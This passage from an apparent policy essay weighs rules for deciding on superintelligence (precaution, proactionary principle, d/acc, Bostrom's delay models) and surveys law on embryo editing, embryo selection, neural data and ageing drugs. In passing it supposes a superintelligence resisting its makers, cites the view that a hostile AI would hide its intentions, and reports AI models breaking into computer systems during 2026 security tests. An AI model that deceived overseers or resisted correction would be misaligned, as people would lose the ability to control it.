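The groups agree most readily about children. Hawley, Cordileone, Garcia and the teachers' union all want companies to keep harmful chatbots away from children. The groups also largely agree that companies should be accountable for the harm their products cause and that people should keep control of AI. Transhumanists like Hughes could join them on all three points.

These critics already disagree about work. Hawley and the unions want to slow automation, but The American Conservative speaks for readers who would welcome robots if that meant fewer immigrants. Sanders would respond to job losses with redistribution, which many on the right would call socialism. Sanders is not alone in supporting a pause on advanced AI, since the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren backed one the day after the Assembly. But Bannon's supporters may not accept a pause that depends on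 trusting China to comply.

The coalition would split most deeply if it turned from machines to human bodies. The Catholic Church opposes in vitro fertilisation (IVF), through which more than ten million people have been born, because it separates conception from sex and usually destroys embryos. Senate Democrats tried twice in 2024 to guarantee access to IVF, but Republicans blocked them. In October 2025 Trump announced a deal for cheaper IVF drugs, and the bishops objected, so the right is divided too. There is a similar disagreement over changing sex, which Sandberg included in his right to one's own body. Sanders defends people's access to such treatment, while Hawley has tried to restrict it for minors. On these questions Sanders is closer to the transhumanists than to the archbishop who spoke at the same event.

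## Rules for deciding about a technology whose effects are unknown

Sanders and Bannon want to restrain AI before anyone knows what it will become, while some transhumanists want to speed it up for the sake of people who are dying now. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why both sides have to decide in ignorance, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

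Leaded petrol, for example, became harder to replace as the evidence of its harm grew. In 1925 the American physician Alice Hamilton warned that lead in fuel would poison people, but nobody could yet show what small doses did. Oil companies could still have chosen another additive. By the 1970s the evidence was much better, but refineries and car engines had come to rely on lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

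Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he advised people to prefer technologies they could still correct and to keep alternatives available so that mistakes would do less harm. That advice is hard to apply to a takeoff. If a superintelligence resisted its makers, they might have no way to correct it, and a fast takeoff would leave them little time between the first clear evidence of danger and the loss of control.

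People can make useful rules about a danger without understanding it. In 1377 the city of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, made travellers from plague areas wait a month before entering, five centuries before anyone identified the bacterium. But some sceptics think we should not make rules about a thing nobody can describe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers one of them, Fearon, by pointing out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. That comparison proves only that unfamiliar things can be dangerous. A podcast interview from July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists "Treating ‘we don’t know’ as permission to carry on as usual" as an error.

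### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Governments agreed on the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not require them to ban anything. The European Union's treaties have included a precautionary principle since the same year.

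Environmental scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 adopted a stronger version. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

For a possible takeoff, the weak version would let a government track AI chips or require testing before anyone had proved that superintelligence was dangerous, provided the measures were worth their cost. The strong version would require a company to show in advance that its superintelligence would do no harm. Nobody can do that today, so the strong version amounts to a ban.

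Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, shares Roden's objection that such a strict rule would also forbid giving up a technology. A regulator who applied it consistently would have to forbid both superintelligence and a ban on it.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 by limiting the strict rule to cases where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about any gain beyond what the cautious choice guarantees. Superintelligence arguably meets the first two conditions, but people disagree about how much the gain matters. Under the cautious choice, most of us will die by about ninety, and transhumanists care a great deal about living longer. Gardiner's rule therefore gives a clear answer only to people who are fairly content with an ordinary lifespan.

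### More's proactionary principle

Max More thinks every version of the precautionary principle is biased against progress. *The Proactionary Principle* presents his alternative, which grew out of the Extropy Institute's 2004 summit, where Kurzweil, Aubrey de Grey and Christine Peterson gave keynote statements. Its central idea is that people must count the losses from restricting a technology as fully as the harms from allowing it.

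*The Proactionary Principle* (2005), a revised version, turns this into a procedure. Those who want to restrict an activity bear the burden of proof. They may restrict it only if its possible harm is severe and reasonably probable, and only in proportion to that harm. They must treat natural dangers on the same basis as technological ones, deal with known threats before hypothetical ones, and set a date to reconsider the decision. More would rather compensate people for side effects than prohibit what causes them.

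He speculates that if people had applied precaution widely in the past, we would not have chlorinated water or X-rays. The record of actual restrictions supports precaution more than he suggests. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms for the European Environment Agency in 2013 and judged that only four were real cases of needless regulation. However, they could count only restrictions that were imposed, not inventions that people abandoned for fear of restriction.

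Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes an online debate with Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More in which Max More stressed the risk of not using advanced AI, since everyone now alive is dying of old age. His own principle does not clearly support this argument. It gives priority to known and immediate threats, such as ageing, but also to irreversible harms over passing ones. It would discount a harm only to the extent that people can adapt to it, and nobody can adapt to extinction. A regulator who thought a 10% chance of extinction was "significant" could restrict superintelligence and still follow More's procedure.

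The futurist David Wood complained in *The rise of AI beware binary thinking* (2023) that More offers a false choice between stopping AI and speeding it up. Wood wants to study when regulation has worked and when it has failed. More disputed this description, and his principle does require decision-makers to consider every reasonable alternative. But he gives no way to rank an immediate, certain threat against an uncertain but irreversible one.

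Steve Fuller, a sociologist, and Veronika Lipińska, a lawyer, go further than More in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). More wants governments to leave experimenters alone, while Fuller and Lipińska want the state to encourage people to take risks with new technologies, learn from the results and compensate anyone harmed. An obvious worry is that rich people would benefit from risks taken by poor volunteers. Fuller and Lipińska could answer that drug trials already rely on volunteers, and that their scheme would at least insure the people who take part. But volunteers could not consent to a takeoff on behalf of everyone else, and compensation would be impossible if it led to human extinction.

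### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer defends a simpler rule, that people should be free to try new technologies and business models without asking permission unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He argues that courts, competition and narrow laws can deal with problems as they appear. His main example is the internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration decided to let private companies lead its commercial development, and American companies came to dominate the industry.

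Thierer's critics can also cite the internet as a precedent. By the time parents and politicians began to worry about what social media did to children, the companies had billions of users and large teams of lobbyists. Thierer can reply that officials in 1997 would have regulated the wrong things, since hardly anyone then foresaw social media. That seems right, and it is a good argument for waiting to fix problems if they will still be fixable later.

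Thierer allows exceptions for harms that are catastrophic and irreversible, but he wants strong evidence before anyone invokes them. Whether his approach would work for a takeoff therefore depends on smaller accidents happening first. The AI models that broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026 provided this kind of warning. But if MIRI's researchers are right that a hostile AI would hide its intentions, strong evidence would come too late.

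### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

All these rules deal with one technology at a time. In 2002, Bostrom proposed that governments instead influence the order in which technologies are developed, a policy he called differential technological development. They would slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up those that protect against them. He reasoned that if research continues, people will probably develop every important technology eventually. Changing the order may therefore be easier than permanently preventing a technology, as Joy hoped to do through relinquishment. For AI, this policy would mean learning to control powerful systems before building them.

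Critics doubt that anyone can tell in advance which technologies protect us. For example, safety researchers helped develop a technique in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. This made chatbots more obedient, but it also made them pleasant enough to sell, and ChatGPT set off a commercial race. Supporters of Bostrom's idea can fairly answer that some cases are easier to judge. Better air filters, for instance, slow the spread of a pandemic without helping anyone start one.

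Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a related idea, defensive acceleration (d/acc), in an essay responding to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin (2025) argues that people should build technologies that make defence easier than attack, without handing more power to a central authority. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which pocket testers detect the virus in a single breath, buildings already filter their air, and about 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps. The outbreak ends within two months.

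Bostrom's rule leaves open who decides which technologies to favour. Buterin distrusts anyone with that power, because a central authority can be dangerous itself. He also thinks armies are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own armies from safety rules.

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argue that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence only three more, nobody has time to build all these defences, so governments must also slow the development of dangerous AI. Buterin's first answer is legal liability for the people who use, offer and develop AI. He would extend it to anyone whose equipment an AI takes over, which would give every hospital and power company a reason to secure its computers. Liability is a sensible way to prevent ordinary disasters, but it does little to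 restrain armies, as he admits, or to prevent a disaster so severe that nobody could be sued afterwards.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so the three bodies could not favour one country. This ingenious design makes central power harder to abuse but does not remove it, because any one of the bodies could shut down nearly all advanced AI by refusing to sign.

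### What a year's delay would cost

More's demand that people count the cost of restriction is easier to assess with numbers. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. Suppose that superintelligence would end those deaths and that only people now alive count. If a government delays it for a year, 60 million people die whom it would have saved. In return, safety researchers get another year, which lowers the chance of everyone dying by some amount, d. The delay pays only if

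d × 8.2 billion > 60 million, so d > 0.73 percentage points.

If the risk is 20% and a year's work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by two percentage points and the delay is well worth it. If the risk is only 2%, the same work removes 0.2 points and the delay loses more lives than it saves. The reduction needed to justify the delay is smaller when the risk is high, because some of the 60 million would have died in the catastrophe anyway. At a risk of 50%, it is about half as large. But even a large risk justifies waiting only if someone can reduce it. Otherwise, the choice is between launching now and never launching.

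The answer depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would end death, and also on whether we count deaths or years of life. For years of life, the table uses Bostrom's figures of 40 years left on average for people now alive, and about 1,400 if they stayed as healthy as 20-year-olds.

| What superintelligence would do | Threshold, counting deaths | Threshold, counting years of life |
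|---|---|---|
| End death from ageing and disease | 0.73 points | 0.73 points |
| Have a one-in-ten chance of ending it | 0.07 points | 0.58 points |
| Add 20 years to every life | No clear answer, since everyone still dies | 0.24 points |
| Nothing about death | 0 | 0 |

If we doubt that superintelligence would end death, the threshold falls sharply when we count deaths but hardly changes when we count years of life, because even a small chance of living 1,400 years adds more years on average than remain in an ordinary life. Slow clinical trials also make little difference. If treatments took ten years to reach patients, delaying superintelligence by a year would still delay those treatments by a year.

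Counting future generations changes the answer much more. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live around the stars of our galactic supercluster, and concluded that each second's delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Extinction would be a far greater loss, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that reasoning, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about one part in a billion. The forum entry *Astronomical waste* notes that many later writers use his phrase for the loss from extinction, although he coined it for the loss from delay.

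Other dangers set a lower limit on this tiny threshold. If war and engineered diseases carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove it, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder weighed these risks against each other in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily it could become rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

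The argument from future generations also assumes that human extinction would leave the future empty. A successionist who believes that machines could be conscious and happy may think that machines would inhabit it instead. The argument further assumes that AI might kill everyone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists name AI as the greatest threat to survival this century, so doubts about that threat weaken their case for putting the far future ahead of poverty and disease.

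### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom noted in 2003 that a utilitarian who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out that balance in detail. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI often make, and he points out that 170,000 people die every day.

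In his simplest model, we either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, they live another 1,400 if it doesn't kill everyone, so launching raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the original 40, the limit falls to 33%.

He then asks how long to wait if safety improves with time. Let p be the risk today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, and m₁ the chance afterwards. The best delay is

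(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Waiting makes most sense when the risk is high and safety improves at a middling pace. If progress is very fast, researchers soon finish the job, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

The formula implies far more deaths from delay than the death figures do. Because people have 40 years left on average, Bostrom sets m₀, the annual death rate, at a constant 1/40, or 2.5%. That would mean about 205 million deaths a year, but 170,000 a day comes to only 62 million. Most people die late in life, so the formula treats many deaths as happening decades earlier than they will. If the risk is 20% and researchers remove a tenth of what remains each year, the formula gives an optimal wait of about eight months. With the real death rate of 0.73%, the wait is nearly twelve years, or perhaps ten allowing for the ageing of people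 now alive.

Bostrom's more elaborate models keep the 2.5% but add a better idea, which is that safety research will speed up once human-level AI exists, because researchers can then study the system itself instead of only its predecessors. He expects safety to improve very quickly for a few weeks or months and then more slowly. He therefore recommends moving fast towards the capability and pausing briefly before wide use, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is a clever answer to Collingridge, because the pause comes when people can examine the technology but do not yet depend on it. It works only if the finished system is safe to study and someone is able to pause at that moment. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, it might come too early, drive the work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

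The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced him, was appalled by Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom did more than almost anyone to establish. In a preface to the forum version, Bostrom explains that he had planned to cover them but set the subject aside and might never return to it. He also denies that his analysis by itself supports any particular policy. Häggström replies that a philosopher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. Jack Clark's newsletter gives some support to this worry, since *Import AI 445* (Clark 2026) introduced the paper under a heading that ended "so we should go for it".

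Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would take anything like these risks to live for a thousand years. Bostrom allows for caution by using a typical figure from health economics for how much people value additional years. But that figure implies that a person would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which seems far braver than most of us.

In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom suggests that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that dies, which raises a deeper problem. On that reading, under his simplest model, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average lifespan would rise slightly. Hardly anyone would accept this. Average lifespan doesn't account for people's rights, and a government can't decide for eight billion people the way a patient decides about his own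 heart.

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and Häggström thinks the builders of superintelligence should likewise have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, but he observes that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from building it quickly. A healthy majority could vote for a delay that a dying minority would not survive. Häggström's condition is still a reasonable minimum, because the dying would at least have a vote.

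### Which inputs decide the answer

| Rule | Who has to prove their case | What mostly decides the verdict on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution | Neither side | Whether the harm would be serious or irreversible, and what prevention costs |
| Strong precaution | Developers | Whether harm is possible at all |
| Proactionary principle | Those who want restrictions | How probable a catastrophe is, and how it ranks against deaths from ageing |
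| Permissionless innovation | Those who want restrictions | Whether people can still put things right after the first serious accidents |
| Differential development | Neither side | Whether protective technologies can arrive first |
| Defensive acceleration | Neither side | How much time is left, and whether defence can beat attack |
| Delay calculation | Neither side | Who counts, and how much risk a year removes |

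In the delay calculation, the choice of whose lives to count matters far more than any plausible disagreement about the probability of catastrophe, although people usually argue about the probability. Including future generations lowers the threshold from 0.73 points to about a ten-millionth of a point, unless other dangers keep it from falling that far. Two advisers who agree on every forecast could therefore give a minister opposite advice, so she should ask whose lives they are counting before she asks for their estimates.

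If only the interests of people now alive count, the decision-maker needs an estimate of how much safer the launch would be after one more year of delay. Nobody has a good estimate of this, and a figure for the total risk can't replace it. Governments could fund research on the question, such as studies of how quickly safety researchers find and fix dangerous behaviour in each new AI model.

Whether a mistake can be reversed matters most when both estimates are poor. A government that delays superintelligence and later decides it was too cautious can end the delay, although it can't bring back the people who died in the meantime. It can't undo any part of a launch that kills everyone. This favours waiting when the case is close, but only if the delay can end. More's fixed date for reconsidering a decision, which he intended as a check on cautious regulators, would therefore also make a pause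 easier to defend.

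## The law on human enhancement

No country has a general law on human enhancement. Legislators have dealt with it through separate rules on embryos, drugs, medical devices and personal data, and they wrote most of those rules with illness in mind. A country can therefore strictly regulate one technology and leave a similar one almost unregulated. In the United States, for example, a company may not start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but a couple may choose among unedited embryos for nearly any reason.

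### Genes that children would inherit

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the person who grows from it can pass the change on to their children. Editing a patient's blood or liver cells is not meant to make changes that the patient can pass on. In 2023, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first treatment that edits patients' cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease.

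Article 13 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), known as the Oviedo Convention, allows changes to the human genome only for "preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic" purposes, which rules out enhancement. It also prohibits any change that aims to alter the genome of descendants, even to cure a disease. About thirty states have ratified the treaty. Britain and Germany have not, but their own laws forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

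The treaty's bioethics committee reviewed the article and decided in 2022 to leave it unchanged, according to the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13*. It did clarify that the first test, prevention, means avoiding a disease or disorder, which officials should identify by accepted medical standards such as the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. This gives regulators a list to consult but does little to separate prevention from enhancement. A gene variant that keeps a healthy person's cholesterol very low prevents heart disease, which is on the list, but also gives that person a healthier heart than most people have.

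The Chinese scientist He Jiankui exposed this weakness in November 2018, when he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Many scientists regarded the edit as an enhancement, because the embryos were healthy and clinics could already prevent infection from the father, who carried the virus, by washing his sperm. But HIV infection is on the WHO's list, so He could have argued that he passed Article 13's first test, and only the ban on altering descendants would clearly have stopped him.

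China's 2003 rules barred clinics from implanting edited embryos but set no criminal penalty, so a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. Since March 2021, anyone in China who implants an edited embryo has risked up to seven years in prison.

American law blocks trials with heritably edited embryos through a paragraph that Congress has to renew every year. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) dates it to the spending bill for fiscal 2016, and the House passed the latest version in June 2026. According to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026), the paragraph forbids the FDA to spend money on receiving an application for such a trial and provides that no such application may take effect. The second provision matters because a drug trial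 can normally begin thirty days after the FDA receives an application, unless the agency objects.

This is close to the expiry date that Max More wanted for every restriction, though Congress has seldom used the occasion to reconsider. *What Rider?*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that a House subcommittee dropped the paragraph in 2019 and that the full committee restored it two weeks later after a brief meeting. It also reports that more than 40 other countries ban the practice outright. In the United States, nothing in federal law forbids privately funded scientists to edit embryos in a laboratory, according to a report in Jewish World Review.

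The paragraph does not mention enhancement, so it blocks cures and enhancements alike. The FDA applies it to mitochondrial donation, in which doctors use a second woman's egg to spare a child a severe inherited disease. Britain legalised that procedure in 2015, and eight children had been born through it by July 2025.

### The companies that want to edit embryos

Several American start-ups have tried to develop gene editing for babies before the law permits its use. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have closed, according to a WIRED report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported in September that she was testing the technology on cells and hoped to show that its benefits outweigh its risks. Another company, Preventive, has raised about $30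 million from backers including Sam Altman and has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, according to Business Standard (2025).

They publicly promote embryo editing mostly as a way to prevent disease, but very few patients would need it. Couples at risk of passing on a disorder can usually test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing would help only couples whose embryos would all inherit the disorder. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that, across 19 single-gene disorders, such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. There could be thousands of candidate couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, but these investors are unlikely to have them in mind as customers.

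At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biologist and entrepreneur Max Berry presented his commercial conclusion on a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". He said that nearly everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby. His candour is awkward for anyone who hopes Congress will replace its ban with a licence for serious diseases. If that licence left a company with only a dozen customers a year, the company would have a strong reason to press for a wider one. Legislators should take that pressure into account before they grant the narrow licence.

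The science is also not ready, and any licence would be hard to enforce because CRISPR often changes some of an embryo's cells and not others. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so an embryo that passes may still carry errors in its other cells. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* describes how three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year worldwide ban in May 2025. Their members also have a commercial interest in the public seeing ordinary gene therapy as separate from designer babies.

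Patents are a less visible restriction. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the more precise editing methods, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes. A company that moved to the Emirates would avoid FDA regulation but might still need the licence.

### What choosing the best embryo would gain

In embryo selection, a laboratory reads the DNA of a couple's IVF embryos without altering it, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. To select for intelligence, the laboratory uses a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants.

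Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated what this could achieve. Suppose the differences among one couple's embryos follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, a figure that the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) calls conservative. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

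1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 IQ points.

This assumes that the laboratory can detect every genetic difference behind those 7.5 points. Real scores capture only some of them, so the calculation should use the spread that a score can predict.

The most accurate score with published results belongs to a company that keeps its formula secret, so outsiders can't check it fully. When two siblings differ by one standard deviation on the score, they differ on average by 0.355 standard deviations on a short reasoning test. The test is noisy, and correcting for that raises the figure to 0.456. Siblings' scores also vary only about 0.71 times as much as those of unrelated people, because siblings share half their DNA on average. The predictable spread is therefore 0.456 × 0.71 × 15, or about 4.8 points, and the best of ten gains

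1.54 × 4.8 = 7.4 IQ points.

Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. A clinic may collect 10 to 20 eggs, but only a few of the resulting embryos survive long enough to be tested.

| Embryos to choose from | Perfect prediction | Best reported accuracy, corrected for test noise | The same score, without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 points | 7.4 points | 5.8 points |
| 5 | 8.7 points | 5.6 points | 4.4 points |
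| 3 | 6.3 points | 4.1 points | 3.2 points |

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which is critical of the industry, gives a similar estimate, putting the maximum gain from ten embryos at about 6 IQ points. The two sides disagree less about the size of the gain than about whether it is worth having. These figures are averages, and on ordinary assumptions about how much siblings differ, the chosen child would still score below a randomly picked sibling about three times in ten. Because researchers built the polygenic score mostly from people of European descent, it works about two-thirds as well for African Americans, which would cut the gain from ten embryos to about 5 points.

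Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. They saw more potential in repeating the selection over several generations in the laboratory, using eggs and sperm made from embryos' stem cells. British law already rules this out, because clinics may use only eggs and sperm from a person's ovaries or testes.

### Where parents may choose

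No federal law limits what American clinics may test embryos for. At least two companies, Nucleus and Herasight, offer tests for intelligence, according to Live Science (2026). Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* reports that Nucleus launched its embryo service at $5,999, including tests for intelligence, baldness and left-handedness. Herasight charges $50,000 for any number of embryos. Parents pay for IVF separately.

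Britain allows embryo testing only where there is a significant risk of a serious disability, illness or other medical condition. France and Germany also restrict it to grave conditions. A minister told the House of Lords in December 2025 that polygenic testing does not meet the British criteria (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2025). This applies even to testing for disease. A couple with a long family history of schizophrenia may not choose the embryo with the lowest polygenic risk of it, although the illness is serious, because Parliament wrote the law for single faulty genes and abnormal chromosomes.

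The Progress Educational Trust's *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK* argues that doctors routinely rely on probabilities, for example when they estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack. This is a good argument for testing embryos for schizophrenia risk, but it doesn't help someone who wants to select for intelligence, which British law would forbid however accurate the test became.

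Couples have found a way round the ban by asking a British clinic for their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company, which ranks the embryos. Femtech World reports that one such company, Herasight, has confirmed that it worked with couples at British clinics, and nobody has suggested that it broke any rules. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the British regulator, responds in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK* that patients have no automatic right to the raw data, and that clinics may not choose an embryo on the strength of such a ranking. But a couple who have seen the ranking can ask for a particular embryo, and the clinic can't enforce the rule unless it knows why they want that one.

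The regulator, the HFEA, wants Parliament to modernise the 1990 law. Its chair was disappointed that the government's legislative programme for the year did not mention reform, according to the HFEA's July papers (2026).

Article 12 of the Oviedo Convention allows tests that predict disease only for health purposes. Intelligence is not a disease, so on a literal reading the treaty restricts tests that predict diabetes but not tests that predict IQ. The drafters evidently did not expect IQ prediction to be sold as a test.

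### Brain implants and the data they collect

The lawyer in the first section, who wanted an implant to search a law library, would have trouble getting one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a device's risks against its benefits for the use its maker intends. Brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection. For a paralysed patient, regaining control of a computer may outweigh those risks, which is why companies such as Neuralink began their trials with paralysed people. No statute forbids the lawyer's implant, but its maker would have to persuade the FDA that faster research justifies operating on a healthy brain.

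The European Union's device rules distinguish between treatment and enhancement. In 2022 the European Commission put equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull into the highest risk class when it has no medical purpose. A headband sold to improve concentration can therefore face stricter requirements than a similar one sold to treat depression, even if both deliver the same current. One reason for the difference is that a healthy user has less to gain and so less reason to accept a risk. But the stricter requirements also encourage manufacturers to look for a disorder that their headbands might treat.

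Newer laws focus on data instead. In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, bought a headset that records brain waves and found that the American manufacturer, Emotiv, kept his recordings. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete them under the amendment.

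In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. None of the four laws depends on whether a device treats an illness, but they define neural data differently. California's law covers signals from nerves throughout the body, while Connecticut's covers only those from the brain and spinal cord. A wristband that reads the nerve signals to a user's hand could therefore fall under California's law but not Connecticut's. Colorado protects neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, so its law does not cover a firm that uses the data only to learn what its customers find exciting.

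UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for governments to protect mental privacy, warns against employers monitoring workers' brains to measure productivity, and advises against non-therapeutic use by children and young people. Governments that follow the advice on children will have to decide whether a device that helps a restless child concentrate is therapeutic.

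### Why no drug has approval for ageing

The FDA could approve a drug for ageing even if ageing is not a disease. The law's definition of a drug includes products intended to affect the structure or function of the body, and the agency has long approved contraceptives, which treat no illness. The greater difficulty is evidence, because a company has to show that its drug has the effect claimed on its label, and a trial that waited for healthy fifty-year-olds to die would outlast the patent. Researchers have proposed blood tests that measure how fast a person is ageing, but no regulator accepts such a test as proof that someone will live longer.

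The regulation of dog medicines shows that the obstacle to approving drugs that extend life is mainly practical. In 2025 the FDA's veterinary centre accepted that a drug from the company Loyal could reasonably be expected to extend the lives of older dogs. Dogs age quickly enough for a company to finish a trial.

The physician Nir Barzilai and his colleagues designed a human trial to get round the problem. It would give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and measure whether it delayed heart disease, cancer, dementia and death, taken together. FDA officials were open to the idea in 2015, but ten years later the organisers still lacked most of the money. Metformin is off patent, so no company stands to profit from a good result. Declaring ageing a disease would not change that, but public funding could pay for the trial.

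Declaring old age a disease can backfire. The World Health Organization planned to include "old age" in its new classification of diseases but withdrew the term before it took effect in 2022, after critics warned that doctors would use it as an excuse not to look for treatable illness. The classification now refers to an ageing-associated decline in capacity.

Some longevity campaigners have turned to local exemptions. The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 lets people with life-threatening illnesses take unapproved drugs that have passed a first safety trial. Montana extended this to all patients in 2023, and in 2025 it created licences for clinics that offer such drugs. A healthy person may therefore be able to buy an experimental longevity treatment in Montana. But a first trial usually involves a few dozen people and shows very little about whether a drug works. Montana also can't exempt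 a manufacturer from the federal ban on shipping unapproved drugs between states.

Próspera, a semi-autonomous business zone in Honduras, goes further and lets companies choose much of the regulation they work under. One company has sold a muscle-building gene therapy to longevity enthusiasts there, and Bootstrap Bio considered the zone for trials of gene editing in adults. Honduras's Supreme Court declared such zones unconstitutional in 2024, but Próspera continued to operate. Customers who have a complaint years later may not know which court will hear it. Because they pay for their treatment and seldom join a controlled trial, their experience also provides little of the evidence that regulators need.

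### Whether Beyond Therapy changed the law

The President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by Leon Kass, published *Beyond Therapy* in October 2003. The report was the most prominent official attempt to consider enhancement as a whole, and it covered selecting children's traits, using drugs in sport, extending life and controlling mood. Transhumanists treated it as their opponents' manifesto. But the council agreed with transhumanists that the line between therapy and enhancement was too unclear to settle the moral questions, and it recommended no legislation.

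It is hard to find any law that *Beyond Therapy* changed. The council proposed legislation in a different report, *Reproduction and Responsibility* (2004), including limits on gestating human embryos for research. In 2006 Congress passed a narrow act against using tissue from foetuses conceived for that purpose. The act is probably the council's clearest effect on legislation, but it has nothing to do with enhancement. President Obama disbanded the council in 2009. The ban on edited embryos came in 2015, after Chinese scientists had reported the first embryo-editing experiments, and its wording does not draw on the concern in *Beyond Therapy* with talent, ageing or mood. The report had much more influence on philosophers, who are still responding to it.

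Legislators have mostly kept the distinction between therapy and enhancement, which the council found inadequate. Article 13's first test, the British rules on embryo testing and Europe's classes of brain stimulator all depend on it. Officials find the American and Chinese bans on edited embryos and the state laws on neural data easier to apply because they don't use this distinction. A laboratory can tell whether an embryo has been edited without knowing the purpose of the edit. But a ban on all heritable changes also stops parents who only want to spare a child a disease.

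In the United States, the criminal law on growth hormone relies on the distinction between treatment and enhancement. Since 1990 it has been a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to distribute the hormone for anything except a disease or "other recognized medical condition" for which officials have authorised it. In July 2003 the FDA approved it for very short healthy children, which made their treatment legal although neither the statute nor the children's condition had changed. A doctor who sells it to a healthy sixty-year-old who wants to feel younger can still go to prison.

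## How AI policy treats takeoff and superintelligence

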